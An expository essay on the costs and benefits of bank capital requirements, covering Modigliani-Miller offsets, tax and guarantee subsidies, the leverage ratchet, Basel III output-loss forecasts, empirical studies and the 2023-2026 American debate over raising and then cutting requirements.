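The Modigliani-Miller theorem holds exactly only if there are no taxes, investors know as much as managers and price risk correctly, and the firm's cash flows do not depend on how it is funded. No bank meets these conditions. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson (2010), in *An Analysis of the Impact of “Substantially Heightened” Capital Requirements*, value the theorem because anyone who says equity is expensive must then name the condition that fails.

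They also tested whether more equity makes bank shares safer, using American banks with over $10 billion in assets between 1976 and 2008. Their measure of risk is beta, the percentage by which a share tends to move when the whole stock market moves by 1%. The median bank had equity of 7% and a beta of 0.90, so a bank with twice the equity should have a beta of 0.45. The data imply a fall to 0.58, about 70% of the predicted drop. The true effect may be larger, because banks with riskier assets tend to choose more equity, which hides part of the relationship.

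### The rise in lending rates

The two sides of the argument fit into one formula:

Rise in lending rate = increase in equity share × (cost of equity − cost of debt) × (1 − offset)

The offset is the fraction of the extra cost that disappears because the bank's shares and debt become safer. Bankers who hold the return on equity fixed assume an offset of zero, and Modigliani and Miller's ideal conditions make it one. For an increase of one percentage point in equity, with equity at 10% and debt at 3%, the results before tax are:

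| Offset | Rise in lending rate | Extra interest per year on a loan of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 basis points | $140 |
| Half | 3.5 basis points | $70 |
| 70% | 2.1 basis points | $42 |
| Full | 0 | 0 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. The formula assumes that the bank passes the whole cost on to its borrowers, and it measures equity as a share of total assets. The example bank in the previous section had risk-weighted assets equal to 65% of its total assets, so one extra point of required capital is only 0.65 points of equity. With half offset, that costs about 2.3 basis points.

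The gap between the cost of equity and the cost of debt is uncertain because nobody can observe the return that shareholders demand. The Bank of England's policymakers assumed a gap of about 10 percentage points in 2015, according to its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). That would give 10 basis points with no offset and 5 with half. They now think the gap may be narrower, because interest rates on bank debt have risen while the estimated cost of equity has hardly changed.

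### Taxes and guarantees

A bank can deduct interest from its taxable income but not dividends. Under a 25% corporate tax, it must earn 13.3% on shareholders' money to give them 10%, but only 3% on borrowed money to pay its lenders. Equity costs 10.3 percentage points more than debt before tax, so one more point of equity raises the bank's funding cost by 10.3 basis points if shareholders' risk premium stays the same. Even if the premium adjusts fully to the bank's lower risk, the bank still loses the deduction on the debt it has repaid.

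Losing the deduction is a private cost, borne by the bank and its owners. A social cost is a loss to everyone taken together. The extra tax the bank pays becomes revenue that the government can spend or use to cut other taxes. Admati and colleagues add that a government that does not want the money could return it through a deduction that does not depend on how much a bank borrows. Elliott and others object that governments have not done this, so the tax makes credit more expensive, which is an economic cost. Admati and colleagues answer that cheap loans are not always good, and point to the empty houses left by the subprime lending boom. Some worthwhile projects would probably still go without a loan while the tax law stands, but there cannot be many, because loan rates would rise by only a few basis points.

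Guarantees raise the private cost of equity in a similar way. Suppose that once in a hundred years the bank's assets fall from 100 to 85. With debt of 95, its creditors would be short by 10, so without a guarantee they would charge about 0.10 a year to cover the expected loss. With a guarantee, taxpayers bear that loss and creditors do not charge for it. If the bank raises its equity from 5 to 10, the shortfall drops to 5 and the expected loss to 0.05 a year. The interest rate on its debt does not change, because the guarantee already protected the creditors, so shareholders lose a subsidy worth 0.05 a year and taxpayers gain the same amount.

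The transfer is only part of the effect, since a bank that fails less often also does less damage to others. Admati and colleagues cite estimates that explicit and implicit guarantees covered 45% of American banks' liabilities in 1999 and 59% in 2008. Instead of requiring a buffer, governments could charge banks a fee equal to the value of the guarantee, but they would have to keep adjusting it as banks changed their risks, and banks would still have an incentive to borrow too much whenever the fee was too low.

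### Deposits and the discipline of debt

The best argument that equity has a social cost is that customers value deposits. People accept low interest on a current account because they can pay bills from it and withdraw cash whenever they like. If a requirement made banks replace deposits with shares, customers would lose these services, with no matching gain to anyone else. The economists DeAngelo and Stulz argued in 2013 that deposits are so valuable that a bank might do best to fund itself with nothing else. Van den Heuvel had earlier estimated that raising required equity by one percentage point would cost at most $1.8 billion a year, in a model where banks fund themselves only with deposits and equity.

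However, Admati and colleagues report that in March 2010 deposits funded 56% of the assets of American commercial banks and equity funded 11%. Banks could therefore replace almost $4 trillion of other liabilities with equity before reducing deposits. They also summarize a reply by Hellwig, a coauthor, who finds that DeAngelo and Stulz's result depends on assuming that an additional deposit is always worth more than it costs to provide and that riskless assets back every deposit. When ordinary loans back the deposits instead, equity makes the deposits more useful as money because a bankruptcy is less likely to freeze them.

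Hellwig's reply is persuasive for moderate increases, although some of the other liabilities also serve as a kind of money. Companies and funds hold cash in short-term bank debt much as households use deposits, and they accept a slightly lower return for the convenience. Kashyap and colleagues cite an estimate that investors pay a 72-basis-point premium for the safety and liquidity of American government debt, and banks may capture part of such a premium. If banks issue less short-term debt, these investors lose a real benefit unless another safe borrower supplies it.

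Another possible social cost is that managers of a bank with more equity would waste more money. Diamond and Rajan (2001) argue that short-term debt disciplines managers, because lenders who lose confidence can withdraw their money at once. Kashyap and colleagues find the theory appealing but say there is little evidence with which to measure the effect. The theory is also hard to reconcile with the guarantees, which weaken lenders' reasons to watch the managers.

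### Old debt and the leverage ratchet

New equity also makes a bank's existing debt safer, at the existing shareholders' expense. Suppose a bank's assets will be worth either 106 or 90 next year, with equal probability. It owes 95, nobody guarantees the debt, and there is no interest. If the assets turn out to be worth 90, the bank fails, legal costs and hurried sales use up 4, and the creditors receive the remaining 86. If regulators make the bank raise 5 of new equity beforehand and use it to repay debt, it owes 90 and survives in either case.

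| Expected value | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, after subtracting the 5 of new money | 5.5 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| Creditors, including the 5 repaid | 90.5 | 95.0 | +4.5 |
| Costs of failure | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Shareholders and creditors together are better off by 2, because the bank no longer risks an expensive failure. But the shareholders would vote against the change, since the creditors gain more than 2 and the shareholders lose the difference. Selling the shares to new investors does not help the existing shareholders, because the new investors will want shares worth the 5 they pay. If the government guaranteed the debt, the creditors' gain would go to taxpayers instead.

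The shareholders do have a reason to borrow more. If the same bank promises to repay another 5 to new lenders who rank equally with the old ones, those lenders will advance about 4.65, which the bank can pay out as a dividend. Its shareholders gain about 2.15 overall, and the old creditors lose the same amount because they must share what is left with the new ones if the bank fails. *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2018) analyses this asymmetry in general. Once a firm has debt, its shareholders resist any reduction, however much it would raise the firm's value. They may choose to borrow more even when this lowers its value.

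Lenders to ordinary companies expect such behaviour and write limits on borrowing into their contracts. A bank's depositors and guaranteed creditors rarely do. The 2013 version of *Fallacies* concludes that a capital requirement serves the same purpose as these limits, and that banks may borrow more than is good even for their own investors as a group. This conclusion is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real banks is hard to measure. Still, the conclusion undermines the inference that heavy borrowing must be efficient because banks choose it.

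### Two estimates of the cost, and a dispute about investors

Kashyap and colleagues did not think they could estimate the long-run cost of equity from historical data. They compared bank lending margins with equity ratios since the 1920s. Two of their three measures showed no reliable relationship after they controlled for other influences, and the third implied a cost they considered implausibly large. So they calculated the cost from theory. In their baseline, new equity replaces long-term debt, and the only departure from the Modigliani–Miller result is the lost tax deduction on interest. With interest at 7% and corporate tax at 35%, each percentage point of equity costs 1% × 7% × 35%, or about 2.5 basis points. The American federal rate has since fallen to 21%, which would lower this to about 1.5 basis points.

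They then made the estimate more pessimistic. In one version, the new equity replaces short-term debt, which is cheaper by a percentage point because investors value it as money. In another, they added a further percentage point, which they call an arbitrary fudge factor. Even this deliberately loose upper bound is only 45 basis points for ten more percentage points of equity. The low figure is notable because The Clearing House Association, a group of large banks, paid for the research.

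Baker and Wurgler challenge the assumption behind these estimates that investors accept a lower return on a safer bank's shares. They agree that the shares are safer, since the banks with the least capital in their data had a beta of 0.93 and the banks with the most had 0.50. But among nearly 4,000 American banks from 1971 to 2011, shares with low betas did no worse than the others, and the least risky three-tenths earned 16 basis points a month more than the riskiest three-tenths. Other researchers have found the same anomaly among ordinary companies. A possible explanation is that some investors overpay for shares that might rise a great deal, while funds that cannot borrow buy risky shares instead. If so, a bank that becomes safer loses the benefit of overpriced shares.

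| Source of the extra cost | Rise in funding cost per point of equity | Per ten points |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tax deduction (Kashyap and colleagues) | 2.5 basis points | 25 |
| Tax, plus a 1% premium on short-term debt (Kashyap and colleagues) | 3.5 | 35 |
| Tax, the premium and a further 1% (Kashyap and colleagues) | 4.5 | 45 |
| Safer shares do not become cheaper for the bank (Baker and Wurgler) | 6 to 9 | 60 to 90 |

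The last row measures equity against risk-weighted assets and the others against total assets, so the comparison is approximate. Baker and Wurgler's figure would come on top of the tax effect. But it assumes that past returns reflect the returns investors required, and shares can do well for decades for reasons nobody expected. The 16-point difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted it for risk. Admati and colleagues say it would take hundreds of years of data to estimate average yearly returns even to within a few percentage points. They also cite Tsatsaronis and Yang, who adjusted for risk differently and found that investors require higher returns from banks that borrow more. The anomaly is a good reason to doubt a full offset, but the evidence is too uncertain to support a precise number.

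Society may not lose this money either. If shareholders of risky banks were overpaying for their shares, they were subsidizing the banks' borrowers, and a higher loan rate partly reflects the end of that subsidy. Baker and Wurgler themselves say that much higher requirements may be desirable once one counts all the private and social costs and benefits.

Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano (2011), in *Optimal bank capital*, tried to separate what more equity costs a bank from what it costs the economy. They used data on British banks to estimate how funding costs change as equity rises. To judge how much equity would protect banks, they used falls in national income in many countries over a long period. Weighing the costs against the benefits of fewer crises, they concluded that the best level of equity was far above what banks had held, and above the Basel III targets. MNI (2011), a financial news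 agency, reported that they did not expect the sharp rise in lending rates that some bank lobbyists predicted.

### Why banks fight a cost this small

Banks strongly resist higher capital requirements, even though ten more points of equity may raise lending rates by less than half a percentage point. They do so partly because they would lose subsidies and transfer value to their creditors. Kashyap and colleagues add competition as a reason. A car maker can survive slightly higher funding costs because customers also care about its brand and engineering. A large company that wants a loan cares mostly about the interest rate, so a bank whose funding costs 20 basis points more than its rivals' may lose most of that business. Small banks, which often know their borrowers well and would be hard to replace, have historically operated with more equity.

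They tested this by comparing American states before and after each one relaxed its restrictions on bank branches, which states did at different times. The data covered 1976 to 1994, and the average ratio of equity to assets was just over 7%. When a state let banks open branches more freely within its borders, its banks' average ratio fell by about 0.3 points. Opening the state to banks from elsewhere lowered it by another 0.2. Competition reduced the ratio most at the banks that held the most capital. After the first kind of reform, it fell by about 0.7 points near the top of the range and by only 0.1 near the bottom.

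The same ten points of equity can therefore ruin a bank or merely inconvenience it, depending on how many of its competitors the requirement covers. A bank that adopts them alone must charge 25 to 45 basis points more than its rivals or absorb the loss. If every lender must adopt them, none gains an advantage, and a company with a $1 million loan pays $2,500 to $4,500 more a year. Any lenders outside the rules would keep their advantage.

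### When the firm pays little and society pays more

Miran (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Stephen I. Miran*, supports the Federal Reserve's plan to ease the requirements, arguing that the burden on banks can hurt the rest of the economy by reducing lending. He is right that it can, but the size of that burden is a poor guide to the harm to society. In the example of the risky bank above, the requirement cost shareholders almost half of what they had, while everyone taken together gained 2. The same distinction applies to the parcel company in the first section. If milder routing software loses the company minutes it had saved by trimming drivers' breaks, the drivers gain those minutes. If the software also avoids better routes that harm nobody, the minutes lost that way are a loss to society.

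A bank can also meet a higher requirement in a way that shifts the cost from its shareholders to its borrowers. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 8 must raise its ratio from 8% to 12% at short notice. Investors often read a share issue as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced, so the price tends to fall, and the bank would rather not issue any. It can instead cut its assets to about 67, which spares its shareholders the fall in price but leaves its borrowers to find a third of their credit elsewhere. *The Leverage Ratchet Effect* explains why shareholders lean towards selling assets even when other methods would be more efficient.

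Kashyap and colleagues recommend a slow transition, so that banks can build up equity from their profits. Admati and colleagues propose that regulators ban dividends for a time and, if necessary, dictate when banks issue shares. When every bank has to issue shares, investors learn nothing about a particular bank from the fact that it does so, and its share price is less likely to fall.

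## What the rules were forecast to cost and what was measured

If higher capital requirements raise lending rates as little as most of the estimates above imply, they should have a modest effect on the whole economy. But in June 2010, while governments were still negotiating Basel III, the banks' own association, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), predicted that the planned rules would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015 than it would be without them. According to HousingWire's *Regulatory reforms suspected dragging down economic growth*, a follow-up study added Britain and Switzerland and put the loss at 3.2% over five years, with 7.5 million fewer jobs. Official bodies forecast losses about a tenth of that size.

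All these forecasts compare the economy under the new rules with the economy without them. If output is forecast to be 3% lower by 2015, an economy that would have grown by 2.5% a year for five years still grows, but by about 1.9% a year.

### From a capital ratio to a loss of output

Most forecasters first estimated how much more banks would charge for loans, and sometimes how much less they would lend, if their capital ratios rose by one percentage point. They then fed these estimates into models of the national economy, in which more expensive credit leads companies to invest less and households to spend less.

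The Basel Committee took the simplest approach in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010). It compared an economy whose banks had fully adjusted to the new rules with one that never had them, and left out the transition. It assumed that banks would keep earning almost 15% on equity, their average for 1993–2007, that the Modigliani–Miller offset was zero, and that banks would pass the whole cost on to borrowers. On these assumptions, each additional percentage point of capital raises loan rates by 13 basis points and permanently lowers the level of output by 0.09%.

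The estimate depends heavily on the return on equity. With a 10% return instead of 15%, the same point of capital adds only 7 basis points. The formula in the previous section, with debt at 3% and no offset, gives 12 basis points at a 15% return and 7 at 10%. The match is partly luck, because the Committee measured capital against risk-weighted assets and used balance sheets from several national banking systems, but it shows where the Committee's estimate comes from. The Committee regarded its figure as close to an upper bound. It calculated that a bank could cover the cost of one more point without raising its loan rates, either by cutting operating expenses by 4% or by accepting a return on equity 2 percentage points lower.

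The liquidity rules would reduce output by 0.08%, about as much as one extra percentage point of required capital, again assuming banks pass the full cost on to borrowers. Banks would need to raise loan rates by 25 basis points, or by 14 or less after allowing for the lower capital requirement on government bonds.

The Macroeconomic Assessment Group studied the transition that this calculation leaves out. The group consisted of modellers from central banks and regulators in 15 countries and several international institutions. Its final report, *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital and liquidity* (2010), starts from the 5.7% CET1 ratio that large international banks had at the end of 2009 under the new definitions. They needed 7%, a rise of 1.3 points. The group's median estimates depend on how quickly banks make that rise:

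| Banks build up the capital over | Greatest loss of output | Time until then | Cut in yearly growth until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.29% | 2½ years | 0.11 points |
| 4 years | 0.25% | 4½ years | 0.05 points |
| 8 years | 0.22% | 8¾ years | 0.03 points |

A faster phase-in makes the loss of output about a third larger and concentrates it in a much shorter time, so annual growth falls by nearly four times as much. Banks with more time can build up equity from profits, cut costs or shift towards safer assets, and have less need to ration credit. Output then partly recovers, and on the eight-year path it is 0.13% below the baseline after twelve years.

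The group's national teams treated shareholders' returns differently. Some held the return on equity constant and calculated the loan rate needed to maintain it, as the Basel Committee did. Others used past data on how banks responded when their capital fell short of target, so their results already include any offset that existed in those years. For one point of capital over eight years, three-fifths of the 97 simulations gave a loss between 0.07% and 0.30%, and several exceeded 0.50%.

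Some of that spread comes from how the models treat central banks. When banks respond only by raising loan rates, one more point of capital lowers output by 0.11% if the central bank cuts interest rates as growth slows, and by 0.18% if it does nothing. If banks also tighten lending standards and turn away some borrowers, the losses are 0.14% and 0.21%.

These simulations did not include the extra capital required of the largest banks. The BIS's *Assessment of the Macroeconomic Impact of Higher Loss Absorbency for Global Systemically Important Banks* added a 2-percentage-point increase in capital for the top 30 banks to the original 1.3-point increase for the whole system. The largest simulated loss rose to 0.34% of output, and simulated loan rates rose by about 31 basis points.

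*Macroeconomic Impact of Basel III*, an OECD paper by Slovik and Cournède, forecast that the rules would lower annual growth by 0.05 to 0.15 percentage points as banks passed their higher funding costs on to customers. If that lasted five years, output would be 0.25% to 0.75% lower. Loan rates would rise by about 15 basis points under the requirements due in 2015 and about 50 under those due in 2019. Their model leaves out any response from central banks, and Slovik and Cournède estimated that lowering policy rates by 30 to 80 basis points could cancel the effect.

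The IIF made the more pessimistic choice on almost all of these points. It included a wide set of reforms in its forecast and assumed banks would adjust within about five years. In its model, banks have to sell many new shares in that time, and investors demand a higher return the more shares they are asked to buy. Equity therefore becomes more expensive as banks become safer, which is the reverse of an offset.

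| Forecast | Time to adjust | Return that shareholders require | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIF | About 5 years | Rises as banks issue more shares | 3% by 2015 |
| Slovik and Cournède | Until 2019 | Little or no offset; customers bear the higher funding cost | 0.05 to 0.15 points of growth a year |
| Macroeconomic Assessment Group | 8 years (also 2 and 4) | Constant in some models, past behaviour in others | 0.22% at worst |
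| Basel Committee | Adjustment already complete | Stays near 15%, no offset | 0.09% per point of capital |

The IIF's forecast of a 3% loss of output is far above the others. The Basel Committee calculated that a rise of 13 basis points in loan rates takes 0.09% off output. By a rough calculation at that ratio, a 3% loss would require loan rates to rise by more than 4 percentage points, adding over $8,000 a year to the payments on a $200,000 mortgage. If each extra point of equity raises loan rates by 7 basis points, banks would need about 60 more points to cause that rise. Higher loan rates cannot explain a 3% loss, so most of it must come from banks refusing loans during a hurried adjustment, or from the other reforms that the IIF counted.

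Later estimates are close to the official figures. *Macroeconomic Impact of Basel III* (2017), a meta-analysis that shares its main title with the OECD paper, pools 312 estimates from 48 studies and finds a loss of about 0.20% of output per percentage point of capital. *Assessing the Impact of Basel III* (Ichiue, Sahuc and colleagues, 2022) simulates the reforms in existing macroeconomic models and finds a net gain in output whenever the model includes the benefits of regulation as well as its costs, though possibly after a temporary slowdown.

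The consultancy Copenhagen Economics, in *EU implementation of the final Basel III* (2021), was less favourable to the 2017 package. It put the permanent cost to the European Union at 0.4% of output and the benefit at only 0.1%, because European banks' average capital ratio was already above 13%, which it took to be the best level based on the Basel Committee's long-term study. The Committee had warned that its study did not point to any particular requirement and that its ratios, which rest on older definitions, do not correspond directly to the new ones. The change in definitions may favour the consultancy's conclusion, because a bank's ratio looks lower under the stricter new rules, so the study's 13% would be a lower figure today. But the Committee's study also used costs near the upper bound, and lower costs would justify more capital.

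### What happened after 2010

Banks added far more capital than the forecasters expected. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group modelled a rise from 5.7% to 7%, but by 2025 the average CET1 ratio of large international banks was near 14%, according to Danielsson's figures. Most of the group's models were linear, so its estimate of a 0.17% loss per percentage point implies a peak loss of about 1.4% of output for a rise of 8 points. The Basel Committee's estimate of 0.09% implies a loss of about 0.7%. Scaled this way, the official forecasts look less tiny, though both are still well below the IIF's 3%.

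In the United States, banks increased their capital substantially from 2009 to 2016 and expanded their lending over the same years. *Courting Crisis* (Kress, 2026) makes this point in attacking the latest American proposals to cut capital requirements. One of its co-authors, Stephen Cecchetti, chaired the Macroeconomic Assessment Group. American banks' share of credit to companies and households also rose between 2011 and 2016. If the new rules had made bank loans much more expensive or scarcer, that share should have fallen.

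This evidence counts against the IIF's forecast but does not refute it, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without Basel III. The American recovery after 2009 was slow, at a little over 2% a year, and an economist who believed the IIF could say that growth would otherwise have been closer to 3%. Lending would probably have grown in those years under any rules, because it had collapsed in the crisis and demand was returning. The euro area went back into recession in 2011, but it also had a sovereign debt crisis, and the growth figures do not separate the effect of that crisis from the effect of Basel III.

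Central banks complicate the comparison further. They kept interest rates near zero for years and bought bonds on a huge scale. If they did this partly because bank credit was tight, their response hid some of the rules' cost. Slovik and Cournède left that response out of their forecast. But a central bank with rates already at zero can cut no further, and the Macroeconomic Assessment Group noted that this could weaken the usual remedy. In that case, the cost should have been easier to see.

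A loss of the size officially forecast would be too small to see in the growth figures. Spread over nine years, 1.4% of output is about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year, and forecasters routinely miss next year's growth by several times that. The smooth years after 2010 are therefore consistent with the official forecasts, with no loss at all, and even with a loss somewhat above the official range. They are hard to reconcile only with the sharp credit squeeze implied by the IIF's forecast.

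The Basel Committee reviewed its own reforms twelve years after the forecasts. Its press release, *Basel Committee evaluation shows that the implemented Basel III reforms contributed to increase bank resilience* (2022), reports "no considerable evidence of negative side effects" on lending or on banks' capital costs, but acknowledges that the rules have become more complex. The Committee wrote the rules, so it has a reason to find little harm, while the IIF had a reason to find a lot. Even an independent reviewer would have trouble isolating the rules' effects, because all the large banks faced them over the same few years, leaving hardly any comparable banks without them.

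### Banks under a higher requirement beside banks that escaped it

Three groups of economists studied cases in which a requirement rose for some banks or loans and stayed the same for others. Their estimates are much larger than the official forecasts.

In October 2011, during the sovereign debt crisis, the European Banking Authority, the European Union's bank regulator, told a group of banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% of risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. It chose the banks country by country, adding the largest first until the list covered at least half of the national banking system. A mid-sized bank was therefore exempt in a country where two or three banks dominated the market, but a bank of the same size was included where many banks shared the market. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, used this difference to compare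 similar banks that were and were not on the list.

The chosen banks' capital ratios rose by about 1.9 percentage points more than those of the other banks, with almost no contribution from new equity. The chosen banks cut their risk-weighted assets by about 16% relative to the comparison group, mainly by lending less. With capital unchanged, a 16% cut in risk-weighted assets raises a 10% ratio to 11.9%, which matches the measured rise. Companies that relied more heavily on the chosen banks then saw their assets, investment and sales grow by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points less. They could not easily switch to the other banks.

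The leverage ratchet predicts this outcome when a regulator sets a ratio and lets the bank choose how to meet it. Conditions were also very bad. Banks had eight months, investors were frightened of European banks, and selling shares at late-2011 prices would have cost existing shareholders dearly. The study is strong evidence about a sudden requirement in a crisis, but much weaker evidence about one phased in over eight years.

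Fraisse, Lé and Thesmar (2020), in *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements*, studied a less dramatic change, France's move from Basel I to Basel II. Under Basel I, every loan to a company required the same capital. Once banks could use internal models, two banks could face different requirements on loans to the same company. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two banks, and their models lead to requirements of 8% of the loan at one and 6% at the other. The manufacturer has the same need for money whichever bank it asks, so a difference in how the two loans change must come from the banks. The researchers also allowed for banks that were expanding or shrinking all their lending.

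One study found that raising the capital required against a loan by one percentage point reduces lending by roughly 5%, though an early draft put the figure nearer 10%. At 5%, a bank whose requirement is two points higher than another's would lend about a tenth less to the same company. Companies' total borrowing fell by somewhat less than their borrowing from the stricter bank, so they replaced some, but not all, of the lost credit elsewhere. The higher requirements also affected investment and employment.

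Spain's bank buffers rose and later fell. From 2000 the Bank of Spain made banks set aside provisions in good years for loan losses that had not happened yet, and banks could draw on these provisions when losses came. The required amount depended on the kinds of loans a bank made, so the rule affected some banks more than others. In *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply* (2017), Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues followed individual loans and loan applications through the boom and the crisis.

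During the boom, a bank with a larger new provision lent less to a given company than the company's other banks did. This barely affected the company, because it could borrow from a bank with a smaller provision. After 2008, companies could no longer switch banks so easily, and larger buffers increased lending. For each extra percentage point of buffer that its banks held before the crisis, a company's credit grew by about 9 percentage points more, its employment grew by about 6 points more, and its chance of survival was about 1 point higher.

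These results do not contradict the Macroeconomic Assessment Group's median forecast that raising capital ratios by one percentage point cuts total lending by about 1.4% over eight years. A comparison of two banks counts a loan that moves from one to the other as a loss for the first, although the national total is unchanged. The French estimate also concerns the requirement on one loan among many, and a bank can respond by favouring another borrower. When the requirement rises on all loans at every bank, no bank can respond this way. The Spanish boom and the European exercise differ mainly in timing, and borrowers were hurt most when a short deadline coincided with a frozen market. A trial that slowed down the routing software of a single parcel company would also need caution in estimating the effect on total deliveries, because customers could move to its rivals.

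### The American argument since 2023

In July 2023, American regulators proposed a version of the final Basel package that would have raised the CET1 requirements of the affected banks by about 16%. Large banks and their associations replied that mortgages and business loans would become more expensive for households and small companies, that lending would move to firms the rules didn't cover, and that American banks would become less competitive with foreign ones. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, responded in a speech that October that the part of the increase related to lending would raise the cost of funding an average loan portfolio by no more than about 0.03 percentage points.

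That figure can be tested against research that the banks themselves financed. The Clearing House Association, which paid for the study by Kashyap and colleagues, merged in 2018 into the Bank Policy Institute, the lobby that led the opposition to the proposal. For the example bank, a requirement 16% higher means going from 8% to about 9.3% of risk-weighted assets, or 0.8 points of total assets. Using Kashyap and colleagues' range, loan rates would rise by 2 to 4 basis points, which is $40 to $75 a year on a $200,000 loan. The 16% is an average, and the proposal raised the requirement more for trading and for some kinds of loans than for others, but the effect on borrowers in general would have been small.

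American banks' results show that a few extra points of capital are not enough to decide which country's banks prosper, which weakens the argument about foreign competition. The leading American banks have had higher requirements than the international minimum for more than a decade, and Kress and his coauthors show that American banks earned a higher return on equity than European ones throughout. This does not prove that more capital raises profits, because European banks operated in economies with slower growth and often negative interest rates, and they might have earned less under any rules.

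In March 2026 the regulators reversed direction and proposed to cut the requirements. The debate shifted to the gains from lowering them, and Miran's statement in support of the plan relied on the same link between capital and lending as the banks had. The agencies estimated that the average CET1 ratio would fall by half a percentage point, from 13.4% to about 12.9%. Applied in reverse, the Basel Committee's long-run estimate implies that this would raise output by about 0.045%, or some $14 billion a year in an economy of around $30 trillion. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's figure implies a peak gain about twice as large. The Committee assumed no offset and full pass-through to borrowers, so $14 billion is a high estimate of the long-run gain. It also leaves out the value of the lost protection.

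### What banks do with capital they no longer need

A lower requirement increases lending only if banks use the freed capital to lend. Suppose regulators cut the example bank's requirement from 8% to 7.6% of risk-weighted assets. Its 52 of CET1 is now 2.6 more than it needs. It could keep the 2.6 and borrow to fund about 34 of new corporate loans. Or it could borrow 2.6 to buy back its own shares and make no new loans.

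The buyback raises the return on equity immediately, without new customers. To lend the 34, the bank must find creditworthy companies that want to borrow at a rate it likes and have not already found another lender. A bank that was turning good borrowers away for lack of capital will make the loans. But most large banks already have capital to spare and were not turning good borrowers away, so the lower requirement gives them little reason to lend more.

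Barr (2026), in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, estimated that cuts so far, including changes to stress tests and the leverage ratio, had reduced required capital for the eight largest American banks by 6%, or $60 billion. He said this could bring a "sugar high" of more lending or market activity and higher profits, but argued that the greater risk of crisis would outweigh it. Kress and his coauthors, who estimated that the March proposals alone would cut required capital by $88 billion, doubt that lending will increase. They expect banks to pay the money out to shareholders, and report that the largest banks bought back a record $33 billion of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026, "in direct response to the agencies' deregulatory agenda".

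The record is real, but the timing makes its cause less certain. The quarter ended on 31 March. The agencies had published the proposals only on 19 March, with comments open until June, and the looser leverage ratio took effect on 1 April. The buybacks therefore came before the new rules had released any capital. Banks may plausibly have been anticipating those rules, because a bank that expects its requirement to fall has less reason to keep a wide margin above it. They may also have had large profits to distribute in a boom. The figure would be more informative if compared with buybacks in earlier profitable quarters and with growth in the same banks' lending.

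The buybacks undermine the claim that lower capital requirements would lead banks to lend more to households and small companies. The $33 billion is not necessarily wasted, because shareholders will mostly invest it elsewhere, perhaps in companies that then have less need of a bank.

Kress and his coauthors ask where the evidence is that lower requirements increase lending. The French study provides some. Its estimate applies to cuts as well as increases, so lowering the capital requirement on a loan by one percentage point makes that loan about 5% larger, and companies that could borrow more invested and hired more. The estimate comes from requirements on particular borrowers, and it probably overstates what a general cut would do for banks that already have plenty of capital. Still, the effect is too large to dismiss, and the data don't support the claim that relief goes only to shareholders.

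Cutting capital requirements appears to work better in a slump. Several authorities cut theirs temporarily during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the Basel Committee's *Evaluation of implemented Basel III standards* reports some signs that this supported lending, and that banks with more room above their requirements lent more. The Committee did not consider the evidence conclusive, because governments were supporting borrowers on a large scale at the same time. Many of the same authorities also restricted dividends and buybacks in 2020, which removed banks' easiest alternative to lending. The American cuts of 2026 came during a boom, without restrictions on payouts.

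## What the buffers bought in safety

The cost estimates above leave out the purpose of the rules, which is to make banking crises rarer and less damaging. To compare the two sides, economists express both as a share of yearly output:

Net benefit per year = (fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − yearly loss of output

The first term is an average over many years. If a crisis costs 50% of a year's output, cutting its yearly probability from 3% to 2% saves an average of 0.5% of output a year, although the benefit isn't visible in most years.

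### A worked example

Suppose that:

- when banks' Tier 1 capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets (RWA), a crisis has a 4% chance of starting in any year, or about one every 25 years;
- each further point of capital removes 30% of the remaining chance;
- a crisis costs 50% of a year's output in total, close to the Bank of England's 2015 estimate of just under half;
- each point of capital permanently lowers output by 0.09%, the Basel Committee's figure from the previous section.

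| Increase in Tier 1 capital | Yearly chance of a crisis | Gain (% of output) | Cost (% of output) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% to 9% | 4.0% to 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.09 | +0.51 |
| 9% to 10% | 2.8% to 2.0% | 0.42 | 0.09 | +0.33 |
| 10% to 11% | 2.0% to 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.09 | +0.20 |
| 11% to 12% | 1.4% to 1.0% | 0.21 | 0.09 | +0.12 |
| 12% to 13% | 1.0% to 0.7% | 0.14 | 0.09 | +0.05 |
| 13% to 14% | 0.7% to 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.01 |
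| 14% to 15% | 0.5% to 0.3% | 0.07 | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The best capital level here is 14%. The first extra percentage point repays its cost more than six times over, and the last ones barely break even. The best level rises to 16% if a crisis costs 100% of a year's output instead of 50%, and it falls to 12% if a crisis costs 25%. Halving the cost of capital has the same effect as doubling the cost of a crisis.

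Setting the requirement too low costs more than setting it too high. In this example, a requirement four points below the best level reduces output by 0.38% a year, compared with 0.18% for one four points above it. The Bank of England's estimates follow the same pattern, with losses that grow steeply once capital falls below the best range. A regulator who is unsure of the right number therefore has a reason to err on the high side.

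### How much capital the studies recommend

In the central case of the Basel Committee's 2010 study, the net benefit peaks at a capital ratio of about 13%, or about 10% if crises do no lasting damage to output. Esho and colleagues report another approach from the same year, which ignored output and estimated that a bank needs capital of 7% to 12% of risk-weighted assets to survive its losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate.

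In 2015, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee chose 11% from a range of 10% to 14% for Tier 1 capital. It added 2.5 points for risks that risk weights miss and half a point for the countercyclical buffer, bringing the benchmark to 14%. In December 2025 it lowered the benchmark to 13%. The underlying 11% stayed the same but now includes the countercyclical buffer, and the allowance for missed risks fell to 2 points because the last part of Basel III should make risk measurement more accurate.

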